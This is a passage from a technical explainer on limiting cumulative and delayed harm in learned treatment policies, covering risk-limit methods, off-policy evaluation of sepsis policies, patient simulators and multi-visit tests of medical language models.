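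Without a penalty on doses, the learner's plans were nearly identical to those of human experts. With it, the learner cut almost every dose to a quarter or a half and often treated patients twice a year instead of monthly. Matheson (2018) reports in *Artificial intelligence model “learns” from patient data to make cancer treatment less* that the simulated tumours shrank about as much as they did without the penalty. But because the penalty applied to doses, the experiment can't show how many side effects real patients would have avoided. The result also depends on whether the tumour model accurately simulated the effect of a quarter dose.

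The main objection to a penalty is that a large enough benefit can outweigh any amount of harm. If the benefit at decision 3 rises from 6 to 20, the stronger drug is worth 20 − 3 × 3 = 11 after the penalty, so the learner now uses it and the total risk rises from 2 points to 5.

Doctors sometimes want this trade, since most would accept more toxicity for a better chance of a cure. But the formula often uses a surrogate for benefit, so a learner could accept real injuries for an improvement that doesn't help the patient. In *Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimens Subject to Stagewise Risk Controls*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) add that the exchange rate between benefit and risk is often subjective and that a rule learned this way doesn't strictly control risk.

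### A limit at each stage

Liu and colleagues instead keep benefit and harm separate. If Yₜ is the benefit at stage t, Rₜ the harm and τₜ the limit, their method maximises

E[Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_T]

subject to E[R₁] ≤ τ₁, E[R₂] ≤ τ₂, …, E[R_T] ≤ τ_T.

In the invented example, a limit of 1 point of risk per decision rules out the stronger drug at decision 3, however large its benefit. The learner uses the stronger drug at the other three decisions, for a total benefit of 11 and a total risk of 3.

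The researchers applied the method to DURABLE, a randomised trial of insulin for type 2 diabetes. Patients started on either a once-daily long-acting insulin or a twice-daily mixture. After 24 weeks, the trial randomised patients again if their HbA1c, a measure of average blood glucose over recent months, was still too high. The analysis included 579 of these patients and 781 who had reached the target and kept their first treatment. Benefit was the percentage-point fall in HbA1c. The risk score came from the number of low blood glucose episodes, on a logarithmic scale.

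| First-stage limit | Second-stage limit | Fall in HbA1c | First-stage risk | Second-stage risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.71 | 1.04 | 0.35 |
| 1.005 | None | 1.62 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| 1.005 | 0.334 | 1.55 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| 0.893 | 0.334 | 1.47 | 0.84 | 0.31 |

The tightest limits reduced the improvement in HbA1c by 14 per cent, but they also lowered the risk score by 19 per cent in the first stage and 10 per cent in the second. The recommended treatments changed more. Without limits, the regime started everyone on the twice-daily mixture. With only the first-stage limit of 1.005, it started 51 per cent of patients on the mixture, and chose it less often for patients with higher initial HbA1c.

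DURABLE was a weak test of planning ahead, because most patients never reached the second randomisation. A simpler method that ignored the later effects of the first treatment did almost as well, lowering HbA1c by 1.46 under the tightest limits.

### What the stagewise method assumes

The method depends on an assumption that Liu and colleagues call "acute risk". The harm at each stage may depend on the patient's health, but the only treatment that can affect it is the latest one:

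Rₜ(a₁, a₂, …, aₜ) = Rₜ(aₜ).

Backward induction requires the assumption that earlier treatments don't affect later risk, because it chooses the last rule first, before anyone knows which earlier treatments the patients will have received. If those treatments do affect later risk, nobody can tell whether the last rule will stay within its limit.

The acute-risk assumption is reasonable for low blood glucose, because most insulins wear off within about a day. It fails for most of the harms in the reviewers' table. For example, heart failure estimates from the three reanalysed trials imply that, when doxorubicin is given in equal doses of 50 mg/m², the first six doses together add about 2 percentage points of risk. The ninth alone adds 3 points, the tenth 8 and the eleventh 10. Under the acute-risk assumption, all eleven doses would each add about 2.4 points, and every dose would fall below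 a limit of 3.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that delayed risks need a different method, and one of their simulations shows how large the error can be without one. In it, an aggressive second treatment carries a risk of 5 units after an aggressive first treatment, while either second treatment carries a risk of 1 after a mild first treatment. Without risk limits, the learned regime gives nearly everyone both aggressive treatments, so its second-stage risk should be about 5. The published figure is 3.0, which is the average when the first treatment is assigned at random with equal probability, as it was in the simulated data.

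The same error can push risk over a limit. Suppose a second-stage rule has an average risk of 1.4 in those data, just within its limit. Half of the patients had the mild first treatment and a second-stage risk of 1, and the other half had the aggressive treatment and a risk of 1.8. If the first-stage rule then gives everyone the aggressive treatment, the average second-stage risk rises to 1.8, above the limit.

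### Forty small risks

Stagewise limits can also allow a high total risk when the acute-risk assumption holds. Suppose a sepsis system makes a recommendation every four hours, and each one carries a 0.5 per cent risk of serious injury. In just under a week it makes 40 recommendations, and all of them pass a check that allows up to 1 per cent. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one injury is

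1 − 0.995⁴⁰ = 0.18,

or 18 per cent. If every recommendation carried the full 1 per cent, it would be 33 per cent.

The risks may not be independent. If the same few vulnerable patients would be injured by any of the 40 treatments, the total risk could be as low as 0.5 per cent. If no patient would be injured more than once, it would be 20 per cent. A reviewer who knows only the risk of each decision can't tell where in that range the total lies.

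A cautious designer could divide the total allowance by the number of decisions. To keep the total under 5 per cent over 40 decisions, each decision could carry a risk of at most 0.125 per cent. This works whether or not the risks are independent, but it never allows the 0.5 per cent treatment, although the total allowance would cover ten uses. A patient who badly needed the treatment on three occasions would never receive it. In the invented example, dividing a total of 2 points among four decisions leaves 0.5 each, so the learner can never use the stronger drug and gains no extra benefit.

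Such small risks are also hard to verify. Researchers would need to observe about 300 treatments without an injury to be 95 per cent confident that the risk is below 1 per cent. To be as confident that it is below 0.125 per cent, they would need about 2,400. Another difficulty is that when a patient arrives in intensive care, nobody knows how many decisions the stay will involve.

### A limit on the total

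Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Cumulative Adverse Risk in Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimens*, limit the total directly. Their method maximises the expected total benefit while it keeps the expected total harm below a threshold τ:

maximise E[Y₁ + … + Y_T] subject to E[R₁ + … + R_T] ≤ τ.

A Lagrange multiplier, λ, turns this into a problem without a limit:

maximise E[(Y₁ + … + Y_T) − λ(R₁ + … + R_T − τ)].

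For any λ, the software can find the best regime in the usual way. If that regime's total harm is above τ, the software tries a higher λ, and if it is below τ, a lower one. In the invented example with a total limit of 2 points, any λ between 2 and 4 produces a regime that uses the stronger drug at decisions 2 and 4. The benefit is 10, compared with 0 when the designer divided the same 2 points equally.

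When λ is fixed, Y − λR is an ordinary reward. Unlike the stagewise method, backward induction can then count a later injury against the early treatment that caused it, provided the injury appears in the data.

The researchers prove that the errors in both benefit and risk shrink as the number of patients grows. They tested the method in simulations and on a two-stage diabetes trial.

Computer scientists call this kind of problem a constrained Markov decision process when the state has the Markov property. They have many methods for solving it, but as Liu and colleagues point out in their stagewise paper, most are for learners that can experiment. Others need large samples or a small number of possible states, and trials of treatment sequences often have only a few hundred patients.

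The multiplier λ does the same job as the penalty β. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show for their own measure of harm that a policy learned with a fixed penalty is also the best policy under some limit. A hospital that uses a penalty must decide how much benefit one injury is worth and accept whatever total harm results. If it sets a limit instead, it chooses the total, which is probably easier to discuss with clinicians and patients, and the software calculates the exchange rate between benefit and injury. But that rate is fixed once training ends, so if frailer patients later arrive, the same policy may exceed its limit until someone notices.

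### Patients far above the average

Both limits apply to the average risk across all patients, so a regime can comply even if some patients exceed the limit. Suppose again that the benefit at decision 3 rises to 20 while the total limit stays at 2 points. The stronger drug at that decision carries 3 points of risk, which puts any patient who receives it over the limit. But the regime with the highest average benefit gives it to two thirds of patients, chosen at random, and gives nobody the stronger drug at any other decision. The average benefit is then 13.3 instead of 10. Two thirds of patients take on 3 points of risk and the rest take on none, so the average risk is exactly 2 and the regime complies.

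Real patients differ, so a learned rule would normally select those with the most to gain for each unit of risk instead of choosing at random. Some patients would still go far over the limit. With doxorubicin, a regime that gives 80 patients 240 mg/m² and 20 patients 540 mg/m² has an average dose of 300 mg/m², which carries a heart failure risk of about 2 per cent. The 20 patients on the higher dose have a risk of about 25 per cent.

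Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Aware Restricted Outcome Learning for Individualized Treatment Regimes of Schizophrenia*, set a separate limit for each patient. If rₜ is the expected harm for patient i at stage t, given that patient's history, their method requires

r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T ≤ τᵢ for every patient i.

The researchers applied their method to a trial of antipsychotics, which can cause serious weight gain. Patients on one of the drugs, olanzapine, had gained an average of 10.1 pounds (4.6 kilograms). The researchers estimated that their regime would reduce weight gain by at least 22.5 per cent compared with competing methods, and improve symptoms by at least 26.3 per cent more. However, the limit applies to the expected gain for patients with a given history, so someone with a predicted gain of three kilograms could still gain ten.

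### A remaining harm budget

Zhu and colleagues had to learn the rules for all stages at once because dynamic programming, the family of methods that includes backward induction, cannot handle a total limit directly. A designer can get around this by adding the unused part of the limit to the state. If B is the patient's total allowance and cₜ is the amount used at decision t, the remaining budget is

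b₁ = B, and bₜ₊₁ = bₜ − cₜ.

The policy receives the patient's remaining risk allowance, bₜ, with the rest of the state, and the software removes any treatment whose risk is greater than bₜ. No patient can then exceed the total allowance, as long as the risk assigned to each treatment is correct.

The budget should be part of the learning, because enforcing it only afterwards can waste it. With a budget of 2 points in the original example, a policy that always takes the stronger drug while the budget allows will use it at decisions 1 and 2, leaving nothing for decision 4 and giving a total benefit of 7. Learning backwards from the last decision, with the remaining budget included in the state, shows that a point saved at decision 1 adds 4 units of benefit at decision 4. The resulting policy saves that point and reaches a total benefit of 10.

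In the opening case, a four-litre budget would have blocked the woman's fifth litre at midnight. A policy trained with the remaining budget as part of its state might also have recommended a vasopressor at noon, when she still had three litres left.

Budgets work best for exposures that staff can count, such as milligrams of doxorubicin, days of gentamicin or litres of fluid. They are less reliable for estimated risks, and any running total can be wrong if a patient clears a drug slowly or had earlier treatment elsewhere. The records are also likely to hold few patients close to the limit, so the policy has the least evidence for choices there, where they matter most. A patient may still need treatment when the budget runs out, and a doctor then has to decide whether to exceed it.

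### Limits on quantiles

A hospital could set a limit on a quantile, which is a position in a ranked group. For example, it could require that the 95th percentile of total dose be no higher than 450 mg/m², so that no more than 5 per cent of patients exceed that dose. The doxorubicin regime with the acceptable average would fail, because 20 per cent of its patients exceed it. But a regime that gave 5 per cent of patients 700 mg/m² could pass, because the rule does not limit how far those patients exceed the threshold. A designer could also limit the average total dose among the 5 per cent of patients who receive the most, but in a trial of 500 people that average would depend on only 25 patients.

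Lei and Qu (2026), in *Risk-Aware Quantile Learning for Personalized Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, apply quantiles to benefit, or to benefit minus a penalty for risk, in regimes with several treatments and two stages. For example, their method can maximise the 10th percentile of improvement to help the patients who respond worst. Their limit on total side effects still applies to the average, so it does not directly protect a patient who has far more side effects than most.

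The learned regimes also often broke that limit. In simulations with 500 training patients, the researchers set a limit for each of two side effects at 85 per cent of its average under the observed treatments. With two drugs to choose from, the version with limits met the first limit in at most 21 per cent of runs and the second in at most 17 per cent. It still lowered the average risk score, from 0.81 to 0.68 when the target was the 10th percentile. The software penalises violations more heavily after they occur, but only up to a maximum, so a regime can still exceed the limits. The researchers prove that violations shrink towards zero as the data grows, but this doesn't guarantee that a regime trained on 500 records will stay within the limits.

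Results on real records were mixed. Lei and Qu used 3,683 two-stage courses of antidepressant treatment, with symptoms measured on a 27-point scale. At the 10th percentile, patients' symptoms worsened by an estimated 6.5 points under the version with limits and 4.1 points under the version with a penalty. The version with limits also had about twice the side-effect score (0.29 compared with 0.15). These results show that including a limit in the formula doesn't guarantee lower risk, but the estimates varied too widely between random splits of the data to show that penalties are better in general.

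In a second application, to 16,265 patients with sepsis, the version with limits produced the largest improvement in organ function among the patients who recovered best. Lei and Qu measured risk by low blood pressure and high lactate, a sign that tissues may be short of oxygen. Both can be reasons to give more fluid, so a limit on them would not curb fluid overload and might encourage it. The analysis covered only the first 12 hours of each record.

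### Harm compared with another treatment

A regime can help patients on average while making some of them worse off than another treatment would have. Li and colleagues give an invented example of four patients who can have surgery or medication at each of two steps. Surgery at both steps gives the highest total outcome, 30, but in half of the cases the patient would have done better with medication. Surgery followed by medication gives 29 and lowers that rate to a quarter.

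They define the harm rate of treatment a, compared with a reference treatment a′, as

HR = Pr(Y(a) < Y(a′) | X = x),

where Y(a) is the outcome the patient would have after treatment a, and x is the patient's present state. Their method subtracts β times this rate from the outcome at each step and then learns a policy in the usual way.

Nobody can observe this kind of harm directly, because no patient receives both treatments at the same moment. Even a perfect randomised trial can't show how many patients are harmed. If 60 per cent of patients recover after surgery and 50 per cent after medication, those same results could mean that surgery harms nobody or that it harms 40 per cent of patients. It harms nobody if everyone who would recover on medication would also recover after surgery. It harms 40 per cent if everyone who doesn't recover after surgery would have recovered on medication.

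Li and colleagues fill the gap with an assumption about ρ, the correlation between a patient's outcomes on the two treatments. For outcomes that follow a bell curve, the harm rate is

HR = Φ((r′ − r)/√(σ² + σ′² − 2ρσσ′)),

where r and r′ are the average outcomes on treatments a and a′, σ and σ′ are their standard deviations, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If treatment a is better by 1 unit on average and both standard deviations are 2, the harm rate is 36 per cent when ρ is 0, 31 per cent when it is 0.5 and 13 per cent when it is 0.9. The data can't show which value of ρ is right, so the researchers recommend trying a range.

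The method was tested on 8,916 synthetic patients with HIV, each with 60 months of data. A policy that ignored harm had an estimated outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 27 per cent. With ρ at 0 and β at 3, the new method cut the harm rate to 12 per cent, but the estimated outcome also fell to 5.32. The published harm rate for the policy that ignored harm is the same at every ρ, although the formula implies it should change, so the comparison is a weak test of how much the assumption matters.

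The method can also miss late injuries, because it compares the immediate outcomes at each step. If doxorubicin shrinks a tumour more this month than the reference drug would have, the method counts no harm, even if the patient develops heart failure years later. To include the heart failure, researchers would have to compare the patient's whole future on each drug, but long-term records can show only what happened on the drug the patient received.

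## Testing a treatment policy on past records and simulated patients

Before a learned policy is used to treat patients, its developers need to estimate how those patients would fare. They usually have only the records of past patients whose doctors chose treatments without it. Using these records to evaluate a new policy is called off-policy evaluation, which is difficult for any outcome and most difficult for late injuries.

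### Weighting the records

The most direct method relies on patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy would have done. It gives these patients extra weight to stand in for the others. In the earlier chemotherapy example, a patient with a one-in-four chance of continuing treatment counted as four patients. Over a course of treatment, the method multiplies the weights from each decision together.

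Let π(a|s) be the probability that the new policy gives treatment a in state s, and b(a|s) the probability that doctors give it. A patient with T decisions then has the importance weight

w = [π(a₁|s₁)/b(a₁|s₁)] × [π(a₂|s₂)/b(a₂|s₂)] × … × [π(a_T|s_T)/b(a_T|s_T)].

Suppose the policy always gives a vasopressor to a certain kind of patient, and doctors give it half the time. A patient who received it counts as two patients after that decision, and as four if the same thing happens at the next decision. A patient who did not receive it counts as zero from then on.

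If Gᵢ is the total reward in patient i's record, the estimated value of the policy is

(w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + wₙGₙ)/(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ).

This is weighted importance sampling, which the developers of the AI Clinician used. Dividing instead by n, the number of patients, would give an estimate that is right on average if the doctors' probabilities are known, but that can vary enormously from one sample to the next. Dividing by the sum of the weights introduces some bias but often reduces the variation (*Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning*, 2021). In practice nobody knows the doctors' probabilities, so researchers must estimate them from the records too.

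### How many patients are left

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 records of sepsis treatment, each with 18 decisions, or three days in four-hour steps. The policy always recommends one definite treatment, and doctors agree with it 80 per cent of the time at each decision, whatever happened before. The share of patients whose treatment matches throughout is

0.8¹⁸ = 0.018,

or about 180 patients. If 1 per cent of patients who follow the policy suffer a late injury, the matching records should contain about two cases. There is a 16 per cent chance that they contain none. A policy that doubled the risk to 2 per cent would still produce two cases or fewer about 30 per cent of the time, so two cases tell a reviewer very little. After a week of treatment, or 42 decisions, fewer than one patient in the 10,000 would be expected to match.

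The real position is often worse, because the matching patients rarely have equal weights. The effective sample size is the number of patients who in practice carry the information in the estimate:

effective sample size = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)²/(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²).

If 180 patients have equal weights and the rest have zero weight, the effective sample size is 180. If 99 patients have a weight of 1 and one patient has a weight of 100, it is only 3.9, because that one patient has about half of the total weight.

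Published effective sample sizes can be extremely low. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) reports an effective sample size of 1.0 for one learned policy tested on 500 patients, because a single patient had 499.9 of the total weight of 500. Long sequences of decisions are one cause, but the problem also occurs with short ones. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) studied drugs that prevent clots after a stroke, with only two decisions per patient. The effective sample size was about 94, or 0.21 per cent of the 44,894 patients. Doctors in that registry used some of the six treatment options 35 times as often as others.

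A common remedy is to "soften" the policy by mixing in some of the doctors' behaviour. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) describes a version that gives the recommended treatment with probability 1 − ε and otherwise chooses as doctors would. When the recorded treatment differs from the recommended one, the weight is then multiplied by ε instead of by zero. In the example with 18 decisions, an ε of 0.1 raises the effective sample size from 180 to about 360. But the softened policy departs from the recommendation at least once in about 30 per cent of courses, so any harm that depends on following the recommendation throughout will look rarer than it is.

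Developers can also keep the policy itself close to what doctors already do. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) does this for rheumatoid arthritis by choosing among the treatments that doctors most often give to similar patients. This keeps more of the records useful for testing, but it rules out any large improvement on current practice.

### Filling the gaps with a model

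Model-based methods use every record, including those where the patient's treatment differed from what the policy would have given. The most common method, fitted Q-evaluation, works backwards through the course of treatment like Q-learning, but at each later decision it assumes the treatment that the policy under test would give, rather than the best one. The result depends on the model's predictions for treatments that few patients received.

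Doubly robust methods start from the model's prediction and use the weights to correct it. For a single decision, the estimate is the average over patients of

Q(s, π) + w × (G − Q(s, a)),

where Q(s, π) is the predicted outcome under the policy and Q(s, a) is the predicted outcome for the treatment the patient actually received. If the model is accurate, the correction is close to zero on average. If it is wrong, the correction can repair the estimate, but only if enough patients have useful weights. With an effective sample size of three, the correction is mostly noise.

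In *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium* (2024), Lee, Chung and colleagues published results from both a model and weighting. Their policy chose the dose of dexmedetomidine, a sedative used in intensive care, every six hours to prevent delirium, a state of sudden confusion. They developed the policy on 2,531 admissions and tested it on 274 from a hospital in another country. Higher scores are better, and the brackets show 95 per cent confidence intervals.

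| Records and method | Effective sample size | Doctors | Learned policy | Random doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,531 admissions, model | – | −0.05 | 0.39 (0.36 to 0.42) | 0.14 |
| 2,531 admissions, weighting | 3.33 | 0.28 | −0.48 (−3.20 to 1.22) | −0.11 |
| 274 admissions, model | – | −0.44 | 0.19 (0.14 to 0.24) | −0.54 |
| 274 admissions, weighting | 8.00 | −0.25 | 0.92 (0.01 to 2.67) | −0.23 |

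In the larger set of records, the two methods give different answers about whether the policy is better than the doctors. The weighted estimates are too uncertain to show whether it is, because they are based on the equivalent of three patients in one set and eight in the other.

There are good reasons to doubt the model-based estimates, even though they look precise. In the larger set, the model ranks random doses above the doctors' doses. It also gives the doctors a score of −0.05, well below their weighted score of 0.28, which should be close to the plain average in the records because the doctors' own policy needs no reweighting. When Lee and colleagues repeated the evaluation on five parts of the records, the model's score for the doctors ranged from −0.57 to 0.44, although each interval extended less than 0.07 on either side. They concluded that the policy might help clinicians but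 needed further evaluation.

Zhao recommends that researchers report several kinds of estimate along with the effective sample size. Zhao adds that agreement between the estimates is only partly reassuring, because they share assumptions about what the records contain.

### Good scores for bad reasons

A reward can be confounded. In the stroke study, Rhee's learned policy seemed to outperform doctors by 0.0101 on the reward scale, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.0002). The reward used each patient's disability after three months, which depends heavily on the stroke's initial severity. Rhee therefore trained a second model to predict disability from information available before treatment, and rewarded the policy only for the difference between the actual and predicted results. After Rhee made a similar correction to the reward for early deterioration, the advantage fell to 0.0025,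 which chance could easily explain. Rhee estimates that the correction may also remove about a quarter of any real treatment effect, which is too little to account for the drop.

Longer follow-up did not solve the problem. With disability measured at one year, an apparent gain of 0.0133 became −0.0004 after the correction.

Weighting can also favour a policy that no doctor would accept. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues, 2021) describes a policy that never treats critically ill patients. Doctors almost always treat them, so these patients' records get a weight near zero, and the estimate leaves out most of the deaths. The policy's score then depends mainly on patients who were never in much danger. A reviewer should therefore check which patients are heavily weighted, as well as how many.

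### Why late harms suffer most

A designer can limit the damage from long sequences by weighting each reward separately, using only the decisions that came before it. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) uses a version of this method for intensive care records. In the example with 10,000 patients, the estimate for a change in blood pressure after the third decision can use 0.8³ of them, or 5,120. The estimate for an injury that appears after the eighteenth decision still depends on all eighteen, so it can use only 180. The method therefore helps most with early benefits and least with late harms, which could make a policy's benefits look much better established than its risks.

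Discharge removes more of the evidence. Suppose 30 per cent of the 180 matching patients die in hospital, and the hospital loses track of half the survivors after discharge. That leaves 63 patients it could check for late injury. At a rate of 1 per cent, the expected number of observed cases is about 0.6, or zero if the records stop at discharge.

Deaths from other causes can also make a dangerous policy look safer. For example, two policies might each treat 1,000 patients with a drug that destroys the hearing of 1 per cent of those who live long enough. If 400 patients die under the first policy and 200 under the second, the first produces six cases of hearing loss and the second eight. A reviewer who counted only hearing loss would prefer the policy under which twice as many patients died. An evaluation therefore needs to show deaths and late injuries side by side, over the same follow-up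 period.

### Simulated patients

A simulator lets researchers try a policy directly and compare the true result with the estimate from records. In *EpiCare* (2024), Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick generated eight imaginary diseases, each with hidden states that a policy has to infer from symptoms. There are 16 treatments, and a course ends when the patient recovers or reaches the time limit. The researchers ran a simulated SMART with 131,072 patients for each disease, trained several learners on the results, and tested each on 1,000 new patients.

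With that much data, four of the offline methods outperformed a simulated version of standard care. The deep Q-network needed the least data to do so, but it still required 2,048 patients, and the largest real SMART had enrolled 2,876. With fewer than 256 patients, it did worse than random treatment. It also failed when the researchers trained it on data from standard care instead of randomised treatment. In the one disease where they made this comparison, its score fell from 77 to −60, because patients under standard care rarely receive the alternatives that the method has to compare.

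The evaluation methods also did poorly. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) in their estimated scores for three kinds of policy: one that copies the treatment in the records, the deep Q-network, and conservative Q-learning, which avoids treatments with little support in the data. For scale, conservative Q-learning scored about 79 in the disease just mentioned.

| Evaluation method | Copying the records | Deep Q-network | Conservative Q-learning |
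|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 2.3 | 35.4 | 37.7 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 2.3 | 10.9 | 10.7 |
| Per-decision | 2.3 | 57.9 | 56.0 |
| Weighted per-decision | 6.7 | 44.4 | 46.9 |
| Regression model | 12.3 | 93.5 | 106.4 |

Most of the estimates were accurate for the policy that copied the records, which needs testing least. The simulated trial had assigned treatments at random, so hidden confounding can't explain the errors. The researchers expected real records to be even harder, but they did not test fitted Q-evaluation or doubly robust methods. According to Rhee, an earlier comparison found that fitted Q-evaluation ranked policies quite well, with a correlation of 0.89 with the true ranking, though ranking policies is less demanding than estimating how much good a policy does.

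EpiCare includes adverse events but not cumulative toxicity. An adverse event occurs when a symptom reaches an extreme value. At each decision, the simulated standard of care tries to avoid such events by withholding any treatment that would worsen a symptom already above a threshold.

*MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, combines simple equations of physiology with neural networks and fits a separate simulator to each of 770 patients with sepsis from MIMIC-III. It also includes a simulator for acute low blood pressure, built from synthetic records. A policy can choose when to reassess the patient as well as what treatment to give. The researchers score policies by running them in the simulator, so they don't need off-policy evaluation.

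Policies trained for the individual patient did best. After 96 hours, with reassessment at fixed intervals, the average organ failure score (higher is worse) was 5.6 with an individual policy and 7.3 with one trained for the whole population. A hospital could not use the individual policies as they stand because, before treatment begins, each one needs a simulator fitted to the patient's whole record.

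The offline results were weaker. On ten test patients, the policy that had generated the training data ended with an organ failure score of 5.2. The best offline learner reached 5.8, and the worst population-wide policy in the main comparison reached 9.3. None of them matched the policy they had learned from, but that policy had the advantage of training directly on each patient's simulator.

MedGym reports safety separately from benefit, and the two did not always improve together. When policies trained on groups of similar patients could choose the timing, average organ failure fell slightly, but so did the share of time with safe lactate levels, from 91 to 88 per cent. The safety measures cover lactate over 96 hours in sepsis and mainly blood pressure over 48 hours in the other condition. They also miss late toxicity, so a policy could cause kidney failure in the third week or deafness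 in the fifth without affecting its score.

Designers can build late harms into a simulator. The paclitaxel simulator described earlier carries bone marrow damage from one cycle to the next, and a doxorubicin simulator could track each patient's lifetime dose and use the published dose curve to calculate their risk of heart failure. But a simulator can only reveal harms that someone built into it, so it is better for testing whether software accounts for a known danger than for discovering a new one.

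### Calculating the risk over a whole course

A simulator normally produces a sample of possible courses of the disease. If the disease model is small enough, software can instead calculate the probability of an event over every possible course, a technique called probabilistic model checking. Suppose that under a given policy a patient has a 90 per cent chance of moving to a condition with 80 per cent survival and a 10 per cent chance of moving to one with 50 per cent survival. Her chance of survival is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77, or 77 per cent. The software solves equations like this for every condition at once.

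Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, applied the method to ICU-Sepsis, a public model built from about 17,000 patient records. The model sorts patients into 716 conditions and offers 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. In the model, 90-day survival ranges from 63.3 per cent under the worst possible policy to 87.5 per cent under the best. At least 53 per cent of patients pass through a condition with low blood pressure under any policy, so that event alone does not show that a policy is at fault.

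Gross then trained a neural network to imitate the best policy, and it reached the same 87.5 per cent survival. The checker also showed that about 54 per cent of patients received the maximum dose of fluid without a vasopressor at some point, and 10 per cent received the maximum of both. In 93.4 per cent of conditions, the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours influenced the policy more than any other input. Gross suggests that the network may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. A policy that does this could be harmless in the model but dangerous in a hospital where the relationship between doses and conditions is different.

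COOL-MC is a promising tool for studying cumulative harm. A reviewer could use it to calculate the model's exact probability that a patient receives more than five litres of fluid before leaving intensive care. But it handles only policies that depend on the present state, so the state would have to include the running total of fluid. The 716 conditions reflect fluid balance only as an average over the patients grouped together. Dividing the running total into nine levels would produce 6,444 conditions and, with 25 treatments, about 161,000 condition-treatment combinations. Records from 17,000 patients would provide little or no data for many of these.

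The answers are exact only for the model, whose probabilities come from the records of American patients treated between 2001 and 2012. The calculation does not remove any confounding in those records.

### Language models over several visits

*Asclepius* (2026) describes how tests of medical language models moved from exam questions to conversations about a single case. For example, *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* compared Google's research system AMIE with primary care physicians on 159 scenarios, each a single consultation. Such a test can show whether a model takes a good history, but the model has no earlier treatment of its own to recall.

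*Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to three visits. Actors played the patients in 100 scenarios by text chat, performing each one once with AMIE and once with one of 21 primary care physicians. At each follow-up visit, the actor reported new symptoms, test results and responses to treatment. AMIE and the physicians could consult clinical guidelines. Three specialists rated each plan without knowing who had written it.

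| Specialists' rating | Visit 1, AMIE v physicians | Visit 2 | Visit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall plan appropriate | 95% v 72% | 96% v 80% | 98% v 81% |
| Treatments appropriate | 87% v 66% | 90% v 62% | 94% v 71% |
| Treatments precise enough | 96% v 62% | 95% v 65% | 95% v 67% |

AMIE's plans did not get worse as the history grew. At the third visit, 98 per cent were free of significant errors, compared with 89 per cent of the physicians' plans. AMIE did less well on the harder questions in a separate multiple-choice test of drug knowledge, scoring 58 per cent with reference material available, though physicians scored only 48 per cent.

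The design could not reveal cumulative harm. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that the scenarios fixed each patient's later symptoms, test results and responses in advance. Specialists might mark down a dangerous prescription at the first visit, but it could not affect the patient's condition at the third. The visits took place about two days apart, whatever interval the scenario described. Google has also tried AMIE with real patients, in single urgent-care visits under a doctor's supervision, according to *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026).

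*ResidencyRL* (2026) describes a later agent trained by reinforcement learning in simulated clinics. On a similar test of 120 three-visit scenarios, its score for management reasoning rose from 80.1 to 88.4 per cent after this training.

*A Self-Evolving Agent for Longitudinal Personal Health Management* (2026) tested memory over longer periods, using simulated users built from the records of 20 patients, with an average of 90 days of conversation each. More than 1,600 tasks depended on something the user had said up to 25 days earlier. Another 180 required the latest version of a fact, such as the current dose on day 45 of a drug whose dose had changed on day 12. A treatment recommendation system needs similar memory, but adding up every dose so far is harder than knowing the current one.

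A more demanding test would simulate how the treatment changes what happens to the patient. A general language model may be a poor choice for this. Mu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *EHRWorld* that models relying on medical knowledge alone struggled to keep a simulated patient's condition consistent through a series of treatments, so errors built up. They trained a specialised model on hospital records to address this.

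Researchers could test a model's memory more simply, without a simulator, by writing pairs of cases like those of the two women with breast cancer who had received 120 and 420 mg/m² of doxorubicin. Each case would mention the earlier total only at the first visit, and the last visit would be worded identically in both. A model would fail if it recommended the same next dose for both women.

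## The sepsis systems and what their critics found

Most research on learned treatment policies for sepsis builds on the AI Clinician, which a team led from Imperial College London published in 2018. The team released its code, and other researchers rebuilt the system, changed parts of it and looked for faults. Some of the faults they found would affect any policy learned from old records, while others matter mainly when harm builds up or arrives late.

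### How the developers built the AI Clinician

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) reported that the treatments their system chose had a higher estimated value, on average, than those doctors gave. Komorowski explains each step of the work in his doctoral thesis, *Machine Learning Approaches to Optimise the Management of Patients with Sepsis* (2019).

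The developers trained the system on MIMIC-III records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. They ran the main test on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American units. The test database covered 459 units, but 331 had recorded fluids and vasopressors too rarely. The developers also excluded patients whose doctors had probably stopped trying to save them.

Each record covered up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis, in four-hour steps. Up to 48 measurements described the patient at each step, including blood pressure, lactate and the fluid balance since admission. A clustering program sorted all the steps into 750 groups of similar patients. These groups are the system's states, and all patients in the same state get the same recommendation.

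Each action combines a fluid dose with a vasopressor dose. Both have five levels, one for no treatment and four for increasing doses, which makes 25 combinations. The top fluid level covers everything above 530 millilitres in four hours, so one litre and three litres count as the same fluid level.

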